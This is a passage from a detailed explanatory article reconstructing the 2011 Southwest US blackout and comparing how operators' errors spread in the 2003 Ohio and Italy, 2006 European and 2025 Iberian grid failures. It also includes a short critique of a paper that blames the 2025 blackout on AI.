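Each further loss pushed more current onto the five lines of Path 44. If their total current stayed above 8,000 amps, an automatic scheme at San Onofre would disconnect San Diego from the north.

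| Time | Event | Approximate current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:27:49 | A generator in Baja California trips (156 MW) | 6,200 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Both Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer trips, and 444 MW of demand follows | 7,800 amps, settling at 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Gila transformers near Yuma trip | 7,400 amps |
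| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | Yucca and Pilot Knob transformers trip | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | San Onofre scheme opens Path 44 | None |
| 15:38:38 | The last island has collapsed | None |

### A promise to restore the line

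APS's operators talked to the technician and concluded that the line was undamaged. They told both CAISO and a neighbouring Arizona utility, as well as the reliability coordinator, which was then the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), that they expected to have it back in service within minutes.

APS could not reclose the line as promised because the phase angle difference between its two ends was too large. The difference was 20 degrees while the line was in service. Once the line opened, power from Arizona had to reach California by longer routes with more reactance. Sending the same power through more reactance requires a larger angle, so the difference jumped to about 72 degrees. Closing a circuit breaker across such a large angle can damage the shafts of nearby generators and cause power swings that destabilise the grid, so APS had a synchro-check relay at North Gila that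 blocked reclosing above 60 degrees.

APS later agreed to these facts in a settlement, without admitting or denying that it had broken any rules. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), the relay could not have reclosed the line until APS changed the relay's setting or somebody reduced generation or demand. The investigators estimated that getting the angle below 60 degrees would have taken about 1,800 MW of redispatch, more than the line had been carrying.

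The operators had training in phase angles, but they could not see the angle difference until they had re-energised the line from the Hassayampa substation. They had also never seen such a large one on this line. At about 15:35, APS was still completing the bypass of the capacitors, the task that had originally gone wrong. The line returned to service at 16:51.

The mistaken estimate did more harm in WECC's control room than in APS's. A WECC operator saw the alarm for the line and promptly telephoned APS. APS said the line would soon be back, so the operator expected to wait five or ten minutes and took no action on Path 44. Waiting would have made sense if the estimate had been right, because the flows would have moved back to the restored line and the overloads would have eased.

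The same operator noticed the Coachella Valley transformers trip but stayed focused on when the line would return. WECC had four operators on shift, in two offices, for the whole western grid. Alarms were sounding faster than the operator watching real-time conditions could rank them, and utilities kept calling to report problems or ask for information. A colleague who was supposed to be studying possible next failures stopped to help with the calls.

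WECC had the authority to order generators to start or utilities to shed load, but it issued no directives during the 11 minutes. In the last of six settlements over the blackout, which FERC (2015) approved, WECC agreed to a $16 million penalty.

### Four minutes in the irrigation district

Operators at the Imperial Irrigation District saw the flow on the S Line reverse and the load on the Coachella Valley transformers climb. They did not know why, because their screens did not show that a line in Arizona had tripped. Forty-four minutes earlier, their contingency analysis had predicted that losing one of the transformers would overload the other until it tripped, but nobody was looking at the display with those results.

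In its plan for the day, the district had foreseen that if both transformers tripped, the Ramon transformer, another link between the 230-kilovolt and 92-kilovolt networks, would overload and trip too. It planned to rely on post-contingency action, with operators starting gas turbines in the district and asking CAISO to redispatch generation to relieve the S Line. But even the fastest turbines needed about 10 minutes to start and reach full output, and the Ramon transformer tripped after less than four minutes.

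The transformer lasted that long only because its relay was mistakenly set to trip at 207% of the normal rating, instead of the 120% that district staff had intended. At 120%, it would have tripped almost immediately. The plan cited the 120% setting as the reason the transformer would trip, yet still relied on operators having time to start turbines. After the blackout, a district operator conceded that there would be very little time, if any, to save Ramon.

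In those four minutes, the district's operators switched in capacitor banks at three substations to support the falling voltage. The Ramon transformer tripped at 15:32:10, and voltage in the northern part of the district's network collapsed. Motors stalled and drew more reactive power, which pulled the voltage down further. Automatic undervoltage protection disconnected 444 MW of demand in about a minute and a half, nearly half of it in the first 10 seconds. Four generators with a combined output of about 120 MW also tripped.

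Two 161-kilovolt lines also tripped within five seconds of the transformer. A zone 3 relay, the kind that had spread the 2003 blackout, tripped one of them. Current on Path 44 briefly reached 7,800 amps, then settled at 7,200, about 800 amps below the trigger.

Meanwhile the Western Area Power Administration was struggling with low voltage on its own lines. At Blythe, on the California side of the Colorado River, voltage had dropped to 88% of normal within two seconds of the Coachella Valley trips. Many motors in the area drove irrigation pumps and were prone to stall. The agency ordered two hydroelectric generators to start at 15:34 and switched in capacitors. It also asked Southern California Edison, the utility north of San Diego, to have a water company stop 80 MW of pumps, and Edison passed on the request at 15:36:48. These were reasonable responses to the local voltage problem, but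 nobody had asked the agency to help reduce the current on Path 44.

One of CFE's generators had tripped at 15:07, and replacing its output had used up much of the company's reserve. CFE lost another generator 10 seconds after the Arizona line tripped, which left it unable to balance supply and demand on its own. At 15:30 it asked CAISO for 158 MW of emergency power for the rest of the hour. CFE's operators did not know about the Arizona line either, and any help from CAISO had to reach them through San Diego's network.

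### The 30 minutes that CAISO expected

CAISO's operators were watching Path 44 and had an alarm for its 2,500 MW limit. They believed they had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below the limit. At 15:35 they called on a 50 MW generator in the San Diego area that needed 20 minutes to start. A minute later they ordered another unit of the same kind, along with two 59 MW generators that needed 10 minutes. San Diego lost its connection to the north less than two and a half minutes after the second order, before any of the four units had started producing power.

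The operators were watching the path limit, which was separate from the 8,000-amp trigger for the San Onofre scheme. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), in the case of CAISO, gives the trigger as equivalent to 3,186 MW at normal voltage, 686 MW above the path limit. The operators on duty were "not uniformly aware" of the trigger and had no alarm for it, and nobody was monitoring it in real time.

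The San Onofre scheme also allowed far less time than the path limit, since its relay would act within seconds once the current was well above the threshold. The difference in units added to the risk, because with voltage on Path 44 at 5% below normal, the current would have reached 8,000 amps at about 3,030 MW.

By the same conversion, the flow exceeded 2,500 MW when the Coachella Valley transformers tripped at 15:28:16, nearly seven minutes before CAISO's first order to a generator. Even calling the 10-minute units at that moment might not have been enough, because they would have been due at about 15:38:16, five seconds before the separation.

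Shedding load in San Diego would have been faster. San Diego Gas & Electric, the local utility, estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW by hand in two to two and a half minutes. Its operators did not know this was necessary, and neither CAISO nor WECC told them to do it. WECC was also watching the path limit and had no alarm for the trigger. WECC's operators noticed the circuit breakers at San Onofre only after they had opened.

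### Yuma and the southern desert

By 15:35, the power that had flowed through the irrigation district's northern network had shifted to the remaining routes further south. The federal agency's two Gila transformers, near Yuma in Arizona, tripped at 15:35:40. The equipment connecting them to the substation was carrying 1,312 amps, above its limit of 1,200.

The Yucca transformers tripped a minute later, which left the Yuma area connected only through San Diego's network. A local power plant producing about 52 MW tripped almost immediately afterwards. Yuma now depended on power that came down Path 44 and then flowed east towards Arizona, the reverse of the usual direction.

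Two more transformers tripped at Pilot Knob at 15:37:41. This brought the impedance measured by a zone 3 relay on the El Centro–Pilot Knob line close to its trip range. At 15:37:55 the measurement entered that range, and the relay disconnected the line even though the line had no short circuit.

The whole southern part of the irrigation district now drew its power from San Diego's network through the S Line. That network was importing power over Path 44, where the current reached 8,400 amps and started the timer at San Onofre.

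### How the S Line scheme made the overload worse

The S Line had its own remedial action scheme. If more than 269 MW flowed from San Diego's network into the irrigation district, the scheme tripped generators at La Rosita in Mexico, which feed the substation at the San Diego end of the line. If the flow exceeded 289 MW, the scheme opened the S Line.

Tripping those generators makes sense when their output overloads the line. On 8 September, however, the line was carrying power to the district's customers, because the district had lost its other connections. The generators were also helping to supply San Diego. At 15:37:58 the scheme tripped three of them, which were producing 432 MW. Demand stayed the same, so the missing power had to come from the north.

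The measurements are consistent with this explanation. At normal voltage, 432 MW on Path 44 corresponds to about 1,100 amps, and the current rose by that much, from 8,400 to 9,500. Four seconds later the scheme opened the S Line. Path 44 no longer carried the district's demand, but its current dropped only to 8,700 amps. In the investigators' simulation, opening the line without first tripping the generators would have left the current at about 7,730 amps. The irrigation district, now cut off from San Diego, lost about 508 MW of demand by 15:40, in addition to the 444 MW lost earlier.

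The S Line scheme worked as set, but its settings were a poor match for its purpose. Engineers had installed it to protect the only transformer that connected the S Line to the district's network. The district had since added another, and the investigators questioned whether the scheme was still necessary. By 2011 it was meant to prevent an overload on a different transformer at El Centro. That transformer was at only 38% of its normal rating when the scheme tripped the generators, and its own overload relay would not have acted below 178%.

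The irrigation district had chosen the settings, and San Diego Gas & Electric had installed them. The utility's engineers checked the scheme against their own protection systems, but the district did not check it against its own. WECC classed the scheme as local and did not periodically review local schemes.

### The separation at San Onofre

Southern California Edison owned the scheme at San Onofre, which had never operated before. It was meant to limit the damage from an extreme overload by separating Edison's network from San Diego's. Edison classed it as a "safety net", a last line of defence against severe and unlikely events, and believed that this exempted it from study. As a result, nobody had worked out what would happen to San Diego or to the nuclear plant if the scheme operated.

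The current rose above the 8,000-amp threshold at 15:37:55 and stayed there. At 15:38:21, 26 seconds later, the scheme opened all five lines of Path 44. Manual load shedding would have taken several times as long, so operators could no longer prevent the separation once the current had crossed the threshold.

The two reactors at San Onofre remained connected to Edison's side, which had plenty of other generation. But the sudden separation made their turbines speed up, and the turbine controls shut both units down about six seconds later. The shutdown partly helped the rest of the western grid. The separation had removed about 3,400 MW of demand, which left too much generation and pushed the frequency up. Losing about 2,300 MW from the reactors cut that surplus to roughly 1,100 MW.

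### Why automatic load shedding did not save San Diego

San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area now formed an island. It had lost the roughly 3,400 MW that Path 44 had been delivering, and its frequency immediately began to fall from 60 hertz. Automatic load shedding was supposed to stop the fall.

Relays in San Diego Gas & Electric's load-shedding programme disconnected 3,080 MW, about three quarters of the utility's demand, within 1.3 seconds. CFE's programme disconnected 512 MW, and APS's disconnected 209 MW around Yuma. The total was about 3,800 MW, more than the island had lost in imports. The frequency briefly stopped falling at about 57.2 hertz.

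However, generators were tripping at the same time. CFE lost three generators producing 459 MW just as its load shedding finished, and smaller ones producing about 130 MW half a second later. It had lost more generation than demand, so its imports from San Diego rose from about 440 to 520 MW when San Diego had no power to spare.

Protection on three large generating units near San Diego was set to disconnect them if the frequency stayed below 57.3 hertz for three quarters of a second. The frequency had stalled just below that level. These units and a smaller one tripped at about 15:38:23, removing another 570 MW.

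The island lost about 3,400 MW of imports and 1,160 MW of its own generation but shed 3,800 MW of load, leaving a shortfall of roughly 760 MW. This sum is rough because demand also changes with voltage and frequency, but it explains why shedding more load than the lost imports did not restore the balance. The frequency then fell below 57 hertz, and most of the remaining generators disconnected to protect themselves.

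Load shedding can save an island only if it stops the frequency from falling to the level at which generators trip. The owners of the load-shedding programmes and the generators therefore have to coordinate their settings for the island that forms. CFE had designed its programme for a much larger island covering the southern part of the western grid. As the frequency fell, the links between San Diego, Baja California and Yuma also opened, and none of the three could support itself. Yuma collapsed last, at 15:38:38, 10 minutes and 59 seconds after the Arizona line tripped.

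### Losses and restoration

Mirheydar lists the demand and customers that each utility lost. The restoration times come from the joint inquiry.

| Utility | Demand lost | Customers affected | Supply fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4,293 MW | 1.4 million | 03:23 on 9 September |
| CFE, Baja California | 2,150 MW | 1.1 million | 01:37 on 9 September |
| Imperial Irrigation District | 929 MW | 146,000 | 21:40 on 8 September |
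| Arizona Public Service | 389 MW | 70,000 | 21:12 on 8 September |
| Western Area Power Administration | 74 MW | Mostly APS customers | 22:23 on 8 September |

These figures add up to 7,835 MW. In a filing the month after the blackout, CAISO (2011) put the loss at about 7,900 MW and 2.78 million customers. It also reported that 22 generating units and 24 small independent plants had tripped in the San Diego area alone. FERC estimated that at least five million people were affected and that more than 30,000 megawatt-hours went undelivered. That is an average of nearly four hours without power across all the demand lost.

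The blackout began near rush hour and snarled traffic for hours. Schools and businesses closed. Water and sewage pumping stations stopped, and sewage spills led officials to close beaches.

Restoration went fairly smoothly because every utility could draw power from a live part of its own network or a neighbour's. None had to use its "black start" plan, the procedure for restarting a grid using only its own generators. Power plants took longer to recover than customers' supply. San Diego's generation was fully back after 39 hours, CFE's after 56, and Edison's, mainly the San Onofre reactors, after 87.

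Confusion over responsibility caused some of the delays. Edison was trying to send power to San Diego, but spent 30 minutes debating with San Onofre's operators what conditions they had to meet before resetting the separation scheme. Recordings also show that WECC, CAISO and San Diego Gas & Electric were unsure who was in charge of what. A San Onofre operator decided alone to open a circuit breaker on the line bringing power back to San Diego, which left that line less secure.

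In Yuma, relays were again set to trip below an equipment rating. APS's operators were restoring customers through two transformers at North Gila and believed they could load them up to their emergency rating. The relays tripped the transformers first, so Yuma had to wait longer for power.

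## How did operators' errors spread in other major blackouts?

In 2011, one control room waited to act because another gave it a mistaken estimate of when a line would return. Investigators of earlier and later blackouts also found decisions that were based on someone else's mistake or made without information that should have reached the operators. Operators in Ohio in 2003 had about 40 minutes to put things right after the first important line tripped, while Spain's grid collapsed in 2025 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation.

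### Ohio, 14 August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

The utility FirstEnergy ran the network around Cleveland and Akron. Its control-room software sounded an alarm and made a log entry whenever equipment tripped or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14 the software stopped doing either, and it did not recover until after the blackout. The operators' screens did not show that the alarms had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about a server fault and restarted the system at 15:08, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

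Three 345-kilovolt lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped. The Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, while carrying less than half its rated load, followed by Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. NERC's report on its own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributes the blackout to people's decisions, actions and failures to act, and calls it pointless to blame a tree.

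Outside callers repeatedly gave FirstEnergy's operators evidence that something was wrong. The Star–South Canton line had already tripped and automatically reclosed once, at 14:27. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the transmission line, called about it at 14:32 and again at 15:19, the second time to confirm that its relay had operated. FirstEnergy's operator replied that no alarm had come in and that they saw no problem. At 15:36 the Perry nuclear plant called to ask about voltage spikes. Six minutes later it called again, and its operator warned that he was close to tripping the generator.

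The operators were treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing had happened. That is reasonable only while the alarm system works, and they had no independent way to tell whether it did. This is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence. Each caller also knew about only one line or one plant, and the screens were the only place where the operators could have combined these reports.

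FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have been able to see the danger for itself, but at about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error because the model still showed a disconnected 230-kilovolt line as in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results by 13:07. While looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

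MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped. It was in a different coordinator's territory, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. Because the model still included the line, the estimator failed to solve, and it failed again at 15:09. The open line C caused the same kind of mismatch in the three-line example. The tools returned to normal at 16:04, two minutes before the line trip that made the cascade unstoppable.

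The investigators simulated more than 800 contingencies on the grid as it stood just before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, and none of them broke a limit. After the trip, two of them would have pushed several lines past their emergency ratings at once. The grid was therefore no longer N-1 secure from 15:05, and a working contingency analysis could have shown MISO this well before the next line tripped 27 minutes later. It is less certain that MISO's staff would have acted on the result, since MISO regarded both the estimator and the contingency analysis as still under development.

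FirstEnergy's planning studies were of little use to its operators. The study for that summer assumed that every transmission line would be available and only one large power plant would be out. On 14 August three generating units were already out, and a fourth tripped at 13:31. AEP's own studies, which it shared with FirstEnergy at meetings in January and May 2003, identified nine combinations of two outages that would probably lead to voltage collapse across northeast Ohio. The investigators found no sign that FirstEnergy had used these findings in its operating procedures. They also found no plan for losing the Perry plant, although engineers had long recognised that as the most critical single loss for the Cleveland area.

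By about 15:46, FirstEnergy, MISO and the neighbouring utilities were beginning to realise the network was in trouble. The only remedy left was to shed at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. Nobody did, and the investigators thought it might already have been too late. The operators had spent most of the 41 minutes when action could have helped unaware that they had lost a line.

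### Italy, 28 September 2003: a request that was too late and too small

Six weeks later, Italian operators lost their whole mainland grid after a failure in Switzerland. At 03:00 on a Sunday, Italy was importing 6,951 MW, a quarter of its load, with more than half of the imports crossing the Swiss border. The best account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) from UCTE, then the association of transmission operators in continental Europe.

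At 03:01 the Swiss Mettlen–Lavorgo line, loaded to 86% of its capacity, flashed over to a tree and tripped. Automatic attempts to reclose it failed, as did a manual attempt at 03:08. The phase angle across the open line, 42 degrees, was too large, as it was in Arizona eight years later, and a protective device blocked the connection. Much of the power had moved to another Swiss line, Sils–Soazza, which was now running at about 110% of its capacity.

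A line can carry such an overload for a while because the metal takes time to heat up. If the current is steady, the conductor approaches a final temperature along an exponential curve, and it reaches its permitted maximum after

t = τ × ln[(T∞ − T₀) / (T∞ − Tₘₐₓ)]

where T₀ is the starting temperature, T∞ the final temperature at that current, Tₘₐₓ the permitted maximum, and τ the time constant, a measure of how slowly the line heats.

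Suppose the air is at 10°C and the line reaches its 80°C limit at exactly 100% load. The line's temperature rise above the air grows with the square of the current, so at 110% load it would eventually reach about 95°C. If it starts at 55°C and its thermal time constant τ is 15 minutes, it passes 80°C after about 15 minutes. If an operator cut the load to 105% at the outset, that would delay this by only about eight minutes, because the line would still eventually reach 87°C. The operator would have to cut the load to 100% or below to keep the line from exceeding its limit.

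The actual line behaved in much the same way. UCTE's investigators calculated that it could carry its average current that night for about 15 minutes, until roughly 03:17. The operators on duty did not know about this limit. ETRANS, the body that coordinated the Swiss grid, had one person on shift.

At 03:11 ETRANS telephoned the Italian operator, GRTN, and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. Italy was exceeding its agreed schedule by roughly that amount, so the request could easily have looked like a routine correction to the staff in Rome. GRTN completed the reduction at 03:21, about four minutes after the time limit. ETRANS also took measures inside Switzerland, but the line was still overloaded when it sagged into a tree and tripped at 03:25.

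ETRANS had a much stronger remedy. Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs, and shutting down the pumps would have relieved the lines from Switzerland without cutting off any customers. UCTE concluded that the grid had met the N-1 rule before the first trip, but only if this measure was counted. The two control rooms had used it in past emergencies, yet they had no official procedure or agreement for it. The grid was therefore less secure than the N-1 calculation suggested, because an operator in one country had to think of the measure and request it by telephone, and an operator in another had to carry it out, all within 15 minutes.

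France, Switzerland and Italy had a procedure for sharing information by fax, set up after the same two Swiss lines failed together in September 2000. The ETRANS operator sent no fax and did not telephone RTE, the French operator.

The remaining lines into Italy opened within about 12 seconds of Sils–Soazza tripping. Automatic load shedding and the disconnection of the pumps held the frequency at about 49 hertz for a time, but generators kept tripping, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. Restoring power to all customers took more than 18 hours.

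SFOE, the Swiss energy office, instead says that ETRANS made its request immediately and the Italian operator responded too slowly. This is hard to reconcile with UCTE's account, which puts the call about ten minutes after the trip. Under either account, a cut of 300 MW was not enough. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), could not agree with SFOE on a joint inquiry, partly because SFOE wanted the grid companies to take part. UCTE's committee also included people from the companies involved, but experts from uninvolved countries had to agree unanimously on decisions about its reports.

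### Continental Europe, 4 November 2006: a switching action with the opposite effect

The 2006 disturbance is the clearest case of one operator's action starting a cascade. A German shipyard wanted to take a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, down the river Ems to the sea. The ship had to pass beneath the Diele–Conneforde line, which carried two 380-kilovolt circuits, and the transmission operator E.ON Netz agreed to disconnect both for safety, as it had done for other ships.

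UCTE's *Final Report* on the disturbance traces the trouble to a change of schedule. E.ON Netz had planned the disconnection for 01:00 on 5 November, and had studied the plan and told its neighbours. On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring it forward to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz agreed provisionally, but did not tell the neighbouring operators, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, until the evening of 4 November. The operators had arranged to reduce the scheduled power trade between Germany and the Netherlands for the original time, but by then it was too late to do so for the new one.

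Shortly before the disconnection, E.ON Netz calculated the resulting flows and found no overload. It did not calculate what would happen if another line then tripped, because its staff judged from experience that the grid would remain N-1 secure. RWE did run an N-1 analysis of its own network and found it heavily loaded but secure, but neither company had established that the combined grid could survive the next failure.

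E.ON Netz opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Part of their flow moved south to other lines, including Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON Netz's network to RWE's. Each company had set the relays at its own end, and RWE's relays at Wehrendorf would trip at a considerably lower current than E.ON Netz's at Landesbergen. A line stops carrying power when either end opens, so the lower setting determined the current at which the line would trip. At 21:41 RWE told E.ON Netz that its safety limit for the line was 1,795 amps, but E.ON Netz's operators did not properly account for the difference between the two ends.

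The current stayed below that limit for almost half an hour. It then rose, and at 22:08 RWE telephoned to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's operators decided to couple, or connect, two busbars at the Landesbergen substation. Busbars are heavy conductors to which lines are attached. The operators estimated that this would lower the current by about 80 amps. Because the situation was urgent, they did it at 22:10 without calculating the effect or consulting RWE. In the investigators' later simulation, the coupling raised the current by 67 amps. RWE's relays tripped the line within seconds of the coupling.

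Operators can't reliably judge the effect of coupling busbars by intuition because it changes the impedance of several routes at once. Suppose 1,000 MW divides equally between two routes that each have a reactance of 0.2. An operator closes a coupler, hoping to give the power another way out of the substation. If this also lowers the overloaded route's reactance to 0.19, that route's share becomes 0.2 / (0.19 + 0.2), or 51.3%, and its flow rises from 500 to 513 MW. The real error was also small, at 67 amps or less than 4% of RWE's limit, but the line had no margin left. A computer can calculate the effect of one such action in seconds if its model of the grid is up to date.

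Lines then tripped one after another across the continent. Within about 20 seconds Europe's synchronised grid had split into three parts, which ERGEG, the European regulators' group, identifies as west, north-east and south-east. The western part had been importing power and was now almost 9,000 MW short. Automatic load shedding kept it running, but Modern Power Systems reported that more than 15 million households lost supply.

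E.ON investigated itself and reached a similar view of the cause. Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006) quotes the company's explanation, "errors of human assessment", which excluded a technical failure. That wording blames the people on shift, who had about two minutes to respond after RWE's urgent call. But the company had given them a rescheduled outage that its neighbours had little time to study, and it had opened the circuits half an hour before the call without knowing whether the grid could survive another loss. The operators could have used that half hour to test possible remedies.

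### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: a remedy that raised the voltage

In the 2025 blackout, voltage rose until generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. To see why this can happen, it helps to know that a transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and its inductance consumes it in proportion to the square of the current. The net amount the line supplies is

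Q = BV² − 3XI²

where V is the line's voltage, I the current in each of its three conductors, X its reactance, and B its susceptance, which measures the effect of the capacitance.

A 400-kilovolt line about 200 kilometres long might produce 120 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr). At 1,000 amps it might consume 180 MVAr, drawing the other 60 from the rest of the grid. At 500 amps it would consume only a quarter as much, 45 MVAr, and supply the surplus 75 to the grid. A lightly loaded line therefore tends to raise the voltage, and something else has to absorb the surplus.

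Spain's grid was short of equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly. According to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), some conventional generators did not absorb as much as the rules required. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell. Operators could connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to do so manually. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, notes in a review that the number of voltage-controlling generators scheduled for that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

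The operators were focused on a different problem, oscillations in the grid. From 12:03, power flows, voltage and frequency began to swing about every 1.6 seconds, mainly within Spain and Portugal. From 12:19 there was a slower swing, with a period of almost five seconds, between the peninsula and the rest of the continent. If such oscillations grow, parts of the grid can lose synchronism and separate. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had agreed a procedure with RTE in France for damping them. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) gives the times of the operators' steps, which included cutting exports to France, connecting several 400-kilovolt lines, changing the control of the direct-current link to France, and disconnecting shunt reactors.

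The steps countered the oscillations, but several of them raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the current on the lines, so the lines consumed less reactive power. Each additional line added capacitance and reduced the current on the others. The operators had also disconnected the reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. They began reconnecting reactors at about 12:26, but by 12:32 only 58% of the reactor capacity was in use.

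| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation; operators reduce exports to France |
| 12:11 | Operators switch the direct-current link to a fixed power flow |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation; Red Eléctrica asks for a further cut in exports |
| About 12:26 | Operators begin to reconnect shunt reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage is below 420 kilovolts, with no notable oscillation |
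| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link opens and the grid collapses |

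At 12:32 the operators had good reason to think the danger had passed, because the oscillations had stopped and Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network. But they could not tell from voltage alone how little capacity remained to hold it down. According to pv magazine, the expert panel found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed from generators and the amount the generators were providing.

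The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators disconnect was also narrow. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well within the limit. The overvoltage relay, however, was measuring the 220-kilovolt side, according to Modern Power Systems' summary of the panel's earlier factual report. The panel found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or did not suit the system.

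The generators behind that transformer had been absorbing reactive power. Losing them increased the surplus and raised the voltage, which tripped more generators that had also been absorbing reactive power. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected too. From 12:33:18 the voltage climbed steeply. The sequence lasted about 84 seconds, which the panel counts from 12:32:00, and the losses were small and scattered for the first 57. Nobody could have reconnected the remaining reactors by hand in the time left.

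Automatic load shedding responded to the falling frequency as designed, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. The direct-current link to France made the shortage worse, because operators had fixed its flow at 12:11 to damp the oscillations and, according to Power Magazine, it kept sending power to France until the last moment.

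The high voltage in Spain was too brief to meet Europe's definition of a voltage violation. Voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's final report reproduced in a blog post, Gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), but the European incident scale requires more than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. The losses of generation and equipment from 12:32 onwards met other criteria, but by then less than two minutes remained before the blackout.

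Whether the operators made an error is disputed. The panel found many interacting causes and did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2026) responded that the findings showed no breach or conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout, and pointed to the oscillations, improper generator disconnections and poor voltage control by generators. A report critical of the company, described by Strategic Energy Europe, claims that reconnecting 11 lines added about 2,400 MVAr and used up most of a 3,300 MVAr margin. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins, whoever was responsible for them, could have prevented the cascade. According to passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, more inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency) would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe.

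### Did AI fail to warn of the 2025 blackout?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the 2025 blackout as an AI failure. According to the paper, the grid used AI extensively, but the systems designed for forecasting and stability support "failed to provide early warning" and became effectively unresponsive.

The official findings do not support this claim. Neither ENTSO-E's summary of the final report nor the panel's briefing mentions AI among the causes or in the recommendations. Xiao and colleagues do not name any AI system running in a control room that day. For the event, they cite only an article about the Portuguese health service, a general article on blackouts and a market-research note. They also describe the trigger as the loss of about 15,000 MW within five seconds, while the panel's reconstruction begins with losses of about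 2,000 MW over 21 seconds.

Their broader argument, that measurements failed to capture the danger, fits the evidence better, because operators lacked some information about reactive power. But that gap would also have limited any tool that relied on the same data, whether or not it used machine learning. The blackout is therefore not evidence that AI failed in a control room or that it would have helped.

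### Five routes by which errors spread

In these cases, errors spread to the next person or control room in five main ways. Data may be missing, so someone reasons correctly but from incomplete information. A model may be outdated, so calculations don't match the current state of the grid. Operators may misjudge how much time they have and choose a sound remedy that takes too long. They may act without testing the effect on the rest of the grid. Or a message between control rooms may leave out what the recipient most needs to know, such as a deadline.

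Most of the blackouts involved several routes at once. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice the danger because they were missing alarms, and MISO, which could have warned them, didn't notice it because its model was outdated. The 2025 case only partly fits the "untested action" route, because the procedure for damping oscillations was established and worked as intended, but it had a harmful side effect on a grid with little capacity left to absorb reactive power.

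| Route | Blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2025 | Southwest blackout of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Ohio: the alarms failed without notice. Spain: operators could not see the shortfall in reactive power. | The Imperial Irrigation District's screens did not show the lost line in Arizona. |
| Outdated model | Ohio: MISO's state estimator included lines that had tripped, and FirstEnergy's summer study assumed that every line was available. | The S Line scheme dated from a time when the district had only one transformer there. |
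| Misjudged time limit | Italy: operators did not know that the overloaded line had about 15 minutes. Spain: manual switching was too slow for the rise in voltage. | CAISO expected to have 30 minutes, but the San Onofre scheme acted 26 seconds after the current crossed its threshold. |
| Untested action | Germany: coupling two busbars raised the current that it was supposed to lower. Spain, in part: damping the oscillations raised the voltage. | Nobody had studied what the San Onofre scheme would do to San Diego. |
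| Unclear message between control rooms | Italy: ETRANS asked for 300 MW when the line needed more relief within minutes. Germany: E.ON Netz told its neighbours late about the new switching time. | APS told others that the line would return within minutes, without knowing that the phase angle would prevent it. |

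## Where could better information have stopped the 2011 cascade?

Advice helps an operator only if there is time to use it before the next piece of equipment trips:

time to detect + time to read + time to check + time to carry out < time to the next trip

Better software can shorten the first three steps, but it can't speed up the remedy itself, so even perfect advice comes too late if the remedy takes longer than the time available. In 2011 the quickest gas turbines in the Imperial Irrigation District needed about 10 minutes to reach full output. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could shed about 240 megawatts (MW) of load by hand in two to two and a half minutes.

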